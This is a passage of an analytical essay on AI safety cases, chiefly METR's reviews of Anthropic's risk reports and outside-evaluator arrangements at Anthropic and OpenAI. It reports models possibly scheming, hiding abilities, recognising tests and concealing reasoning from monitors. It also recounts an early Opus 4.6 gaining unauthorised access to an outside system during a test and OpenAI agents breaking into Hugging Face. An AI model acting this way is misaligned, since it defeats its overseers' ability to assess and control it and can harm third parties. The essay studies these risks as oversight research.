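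This criticism is partly unfair to the 2024 papers. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that they concentrate on deployment, which for them includes use inside the company, and say that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about training. Buhl and colleagues say that safety cases may also inform the decision to start a training run. But all of them use release as their main example, and OpenAI's finding suggests that this focus can miss problems that develop during training. The gap in Astra's work grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. A developer that checked for such gaps throughout training could have stopped to investigate before the model was finished.

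The comparison with aircraft has a weakness, though. Aircraft engineers can predict fairly well what a design choice will do, while OpenAI couldn't say for certain, even afterwards, which part of its training had made Astra hold back. Bloomfield and Rushby, who also come from traditional engineering, put more weight on this difference. They accept that developers currently have to test models from the outside, but conclude that such tests give very low confidence. They recommend building protection around the model, with guards and several layers of defence, so that safety depends less on understanding it. In 2024 they found no mention of such methods in the company and government frameworks they examined. OpenAI has since described layered defences for its research systems, though mainly against attacks.

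Feakins and colleagues' example also shows how hard it is to assess the effect of a training decision. They cite OpenAI and Apollo's work on covert actions, in which the measured rate fell from over 10% to under 1%, as a case of risk reduction. An engineer could enter those figures in a hazard log, but OpenAI warned that the results might be distorted because models were getting better at recognising tests, so the true reduction could be smaller.

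Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in January 2025 that AI companies were unlikely to make safety cases that justify high confidence if very powerful AI arrived within a few years. To do so, they would need much better security against theft of their models and a convincing answer to the possibility that a model is scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims. He also feared that writing a safety case would harm researchers' thinking, because their task would be to argue that a model is safe. He would rather they gathered evidence about the risk, whether or not it supported that conclusion.

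Mylius replies that a systematic search for hazards is useful even if the company never produces a high-confidence case, because it gives decision-makers a better idea of the risk. This is a good reason to look for hazards, but Mylius is conceding Greenblatt's prediction. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does what Greenblatt wants, since engineers gather evidence about risk throughout development. They think his objection applies to cases written at the end to confirm a decision, which engineers also condemn.

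That reply describes safety cases at their best. The Nimrod safety case came from an industry with long experience of safety engineering, and it still assumed that the aircraft was safe. Greenblatt's fear is the confirmation bias that SCSC and Leveson warned of, and AI developers have at least as much reason to want a favourable answer. Clymer and colleagues offer a more practical remedy, in which independent experts write a "risk case" against the model so that whoever decides on its release hears both sides. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities considered risk cases and rejected them, and that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases. But Clymer and colleagues propose a second document by different authors, which is close to what SCSC recommends. It would work only if those authors had access to the model and the original test records.

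The value of a safety case also depends on what a company would do if it couldn't make a convincing one. A British offshore operator in that position would have to shut down. Greenblatt doubts that AI companies would slow down on their own. If he is right, a company that intends to release its model anyway would do more good by publishing an honest estimate of the danger than by arguing that the model is safe.

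## How published safety arguments for AI models have stood up to review

Since October 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published risk reports in which it estimates how much catastrophic risk its models pose and gives its arguments and evidence. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of these reports. It agreed each time that the risk was low, but its criticism of the evidence became harsher over time.

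### The pilot report

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, considered whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both already in public use, might of their own accord take harmful actions that contributed to a later catastrophe. They examined nine ways this could happen, such as a model hiding flaws in code or corrupting its successors' training data, and judged the risk very low but not fully negligible. Three general claims supported this conclusion: Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

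For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied unredacted drafts, a critical review by another Anthropic team, sample test data, and staff answers in writing and on calls. At METR's request, Anthropic also filled in a checklist of the assumptions METR's judgement depended on, but METR could not publish the answers.

METR agreed that the risk was low, but objected mainly to the claim about hidden reasoning. A model may need to write out its reasoning to plan a complicated deception, but not to have a simple misaligned thought, so its written reasoning could look innocent. METR considered this unlikely in Opus 4, and not very dangerous in a model with such limited abilities.

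Anthropic published both reviews with the report. METR commented on drafts as well as the final text. An earlier version of its review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Bowman and colleagues revised their threat models and practices as a result, though they did not accept every criticism.

### Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the same kind of risk from its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, as "very low but not negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses the four main claims separately:

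| Anthropic's claim | METR's view | An objection METR raised |
|---|---|---|
| Current training is unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals | Mostly agrees | Such goals could also come from stages of training that the argument neglects |
| A wide range of tests found no evidence of such goals | Agrees | The model may have recognised the tests |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | Uncertain | Nobody trained the model to hide things, to see how well it could |
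| Limits on its secret reasoning and long-term planning make great harm very difficult under the existing safeguards | Agrees | The main evidence on its abilities is a small staff survey |

METR read the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and thought the removals were reasonable. It also sent Anthropic more than two dozen questions. In reply, Anthropic disclosed that one experiment had faulty methods and had probably overstated the model's skill. The experiment tested whether the model could do a suspicious side task during ordinary work without being noticed. METR became slightly less worried about that skill, but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected faults.

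METR agreed with the overall rating but said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

METR's statement that there had been "no major incidents" was weaker support than it seemed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test in January 2026. The testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found the incident only in August, while collecting records to share with METR, because an earlier search had missed that set of records. The incident doesn't contradict METR's statement, because it happened before the model's public release and was not a catastrophe.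 But nobody had noticed it when METR wrote its review in March, so the statement could only cover incidents that people knew about.

### A survey of 16 people

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) also covers the risk that a model able to do research by itself could advance dangerous technology, including AI, faster than people could make it safe. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and any less capable Claude model posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe in this way, because Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research.

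Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, so the tests could no longer rule out that ability. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

METR concluded in May that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR had seen the survey questions, summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations, an internal review, and some internal data on whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey's flaws.

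The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 people could have put the chance at 40%, which is far from a very low risk, and still chosen that answer.

Five of the 16 participants initially gave a less reassuring answer than the other 11. Anthropic went back to those five and reported afterwards that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Following up only on the unwelcome answers could bias the result, because some of the other 11 may also have misread the question, and nobody asked them.

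One of the five people never gave a direct answer, but Anthropic counted this person among those who thought the model fell short. METR treated the miscount as a significant issue in its original review, then dropped the point from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

The survey's wording may also have influenced staff. They were told in its opening lines that it was a main input in deciding whether the model belonged in a higher risk category. The key question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months.

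METR considered the small sample a minor issue, but a sample of 16 can easily miss a minority view. If one in ten researchers at the company thought the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time.

METR also doubted that people can judge such things accurately. In its own 2025 trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by 19%. The trial suggests that such impressions can be badly wrong, but not that Anthropic's staff underrated the AI, since the programmers in the trial overrated it.

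A perfect survey would still have left two gaps in the argument. If AI did all the programming, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, research could speed up enormously without being fully automated. Anthropic also used AI research as an early indicator for other fields, on the view that models would automate it before, say, research on biological weapons. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it. METR's ratings separate the facts from the reasoning:

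| Step in Anthropic's argument | Reasoning | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 can't fully automate research, or come very close | Significant issues | Agrees |
| That is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Agrees |

METR doubted the middle step but still accepted the conclusion because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating much of any dangerous field. With only Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

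Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right even though its case was inadequate. But the months of public use that helped to persuade METR hadn't happened when Anthropic released the model. As with a new airliner, evidence from use could help to justify keeping the model in service, but not releasing it.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is closer in form to an engineer's safety case. Its section on misalignment, which covers models whose aims differ from those their developer intended, has eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims. One is that the company has thought of enough ways for harm to happen, which corresponds to the claim about the search for hazards in the tank example. A section on limitations lists possible errors, including that models may be better at covert action, or recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. The report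 covers some unreleased models as well as public ones.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the section for METR, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They described their review as "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident its methods would reveal a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

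Jurkovic and colleagues agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less credit to safeguards or to training in good behaviour. This makes sense given the available evidence. A model that can't carry out a long and difficult plan is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, whatever its aims and however weak the safeguards. Many outsiders use the models and can see them fail at long tasks, but nobody can observe a model's aims as directly, especially if the model can tell it is being tested.

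A model might still hide its abilities. Anthropic argued in the pilot report that a misaligned model would gain little from this, because people give an unreliable model fewer opportunities for sabotage. METR disagreed because a misaligned model might mislead researchers about the trend and wait for a better opportunity.

Safety arguments that rest on a model's limited ability are also the most certain to weaken. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but says those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR had much more access than before, and it also studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports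 METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to the research probably caused more than half of the acceleration. An argument from limited ability that was sound in July may therefore not have stayed sound for long.

### Genuine or theatrical

The tests for telling a genuine safety case from theatre give a mixed result for Anthropic's reports.

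Anthropic admits uncertainty in specific terms and discloses some of its own mistakes. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discusses several mistakes from the August report, including one in which Anthropic trained a production model directly on misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has also published critics' reviews and revised its text in response. A company that wanted only a favourable document would have little reason to do any of this.

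Anthropic has also changed its rating. In February 2026 it rated the risk of sabotage from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". By April it called the misalignment risk very low but higher than before, and by August it called the risk low. These changes suggest that the conclusion wasn't fixed in advance. But Anthropic gives the rating in words instead of numbers, so a reader can't tell how much the risk rose between "very low" and "low", or how much further it could rise before Anthropic had to act.

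On the other hand, Anthropic kept its February conclusion about automated research after the main support for it was seriously weakened. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the August report, in which Anthropic concedes objections without changing its conclusions. Keeping a conclusion isn't always a fault, since it can have other good support. METR also kept the February conclusion, but it named the evidence it was relying on instead, so readers can judge it. Anthropic should do the same when it keeps a conclusion after losing an argument for it.

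Anthropic also does poorly at saying what would have changed its mind. In 2025 METR asked the company which pieces of evidence, had they turned out differently, would have changed its conclusion. Reviewing the next report, METR noted that Anthropic had never said how often, or in what way, a model would have to misbehave before the company concluded that the model had dangerous goals. Without such a limit, Anthropic can describe each new incident as minor. Anthropic did list the claims that had to stay true for its conclusion to cover later models, much like a tank's operating limits. METR wanted it to add the claim that no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale with weaker safeguards.

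Thresholds need the same scrutiny. The August report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to company policy. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, since early definitions of such thresholds were vague. A reviewer should still check whether the company chose the new threshold before or after it saw the results.

Much of the evidence is still not public. METR generally thought the redactions to the first two reports were fair, and said they had little effect on its conclusions about Opus 4.6. In November 2026, however, Anthropic's redactions to METR's study of research speed included some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk. Secrecy doesn't make a case theatrical, and competitors could certainly use some of this material. But the public has to take METR's word for the redacted findings, and METR could see only what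 Anthropic agreed to show it.

### Whether any release changed

METR finished each of these reviews after Anthropic had started using the model, so none of them could have stopped a model from going into use. There is no public example of a risk report that changed a release decision.

The nearest case is Anthropic's Mythos class of models. In a statement reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, says that Anthropic had the first of these models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger protections against misuse by hackers. Until then it offered them only to a limited set of partners for cyber defence. Amodei thinks the delay probably lost the company much of a lead of several months. If he is right, Anthropic delayed a release over safety and lost ground by doing so. But the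 concern was about hackers, not misalignment or automated research, and Amodei does not attribute the delay to a risk report.

Anthropic's policy gives its risk reports little formal power. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy calls for a report every three to six months, and senior executives, the board and a separate trust can object to major advances in capability. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the policy a plan of action, not a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objects that this version abandons earlier promises to slow down or stop if Anthropic couldn't give enough assurance about the risk. Amodei replies that the company needs the flexibility. Flexibility helps if a rule is badly written, but it also means that an unfavourable risk report would not automatically stop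 anything.

### What reviewers may see and publish

Until the autumn of 2026, Anthropic could veto METR's reviews of its risk reports. It never did, and it made no redactions to the May review or to the October review of the misalignment section. METR was free to say publicly that the May review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if it had never appeared.

In September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic said it would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October, and OpenAI named four "embedded assessors" in November. OpenAI's most detailed public terms are those for Apollo Research, which had earlier worked with it on covert actions by models:

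| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with office space and company computers | Six people for four months |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Material needed to assess four agreed claims, for specific models and periods |
| What the company can block | Narrowly defined details, but not the findings | Confidential details, including evidence behind a finding, but not merely because it is unfavourable |
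| What the reviewer can do about it | Dispute a redaction publicly without revealing the content | Explain how a redaction affects its conclusions |

The details about Anthropic come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which also reports that Anthropic's other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The limits on Apollo's access come from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, and the publication rules come from Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

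The biggest practical difference may be in how reviewers learn about things they didn't know to ask about. Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

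In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to staff and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. With restricted access to staff, assessors could still miss facts like the cleaned floats at the terminal, which staff are unlikely to mention in a meeting arranged by management.

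OpenAI's scheme also has strengths. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and another assessor, Goodfire, will analyse models during training. Problems found at that stage could still lead to changes in the finished model, whereas METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports came too late for that.

OpenAI mainly publishes system cards, which describe a model's test results at release. In an August 2026 update on its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI reported that neither new version reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and kept the existing safeguards on that basis. Such a result is useful, but it doesn't include a justification for the threshold, which Buhl and colleagues would require. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch reports, resigned in October 2026. In a statement quoted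 in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he said that AI companies weren't nearly careful enough and that better rules alone wouldn't fix this.

Google and Meta have also accepted some outside review by taking part, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside these companies could escape their developers' control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives the results and notes that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies' redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. METR wrote the assessment, so the companies had their practices tested but did not have to set out and defend an argument of their own.

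In January 2026, before most of these reviews, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a more demanding system in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Outside auditors would use confidential information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with set standards. The proposal's four levels of assurance range from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checks that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The October review of Anthropic's misalignment section, based on a single document, is at the low end of that range. METR's embedded team should be able to go much further, but neither company's arrangement is designed to detect deliberate deception by the developer.

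Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own reviewers, and both chose METR. An offshore operator can't choose its regulator, and the regulator doesn't need the operator's permission to review it again the next year. METR has criticised Anthropic in public and kept its access, which is encouraging. But it has not yet told either company that a model is too risky to release.
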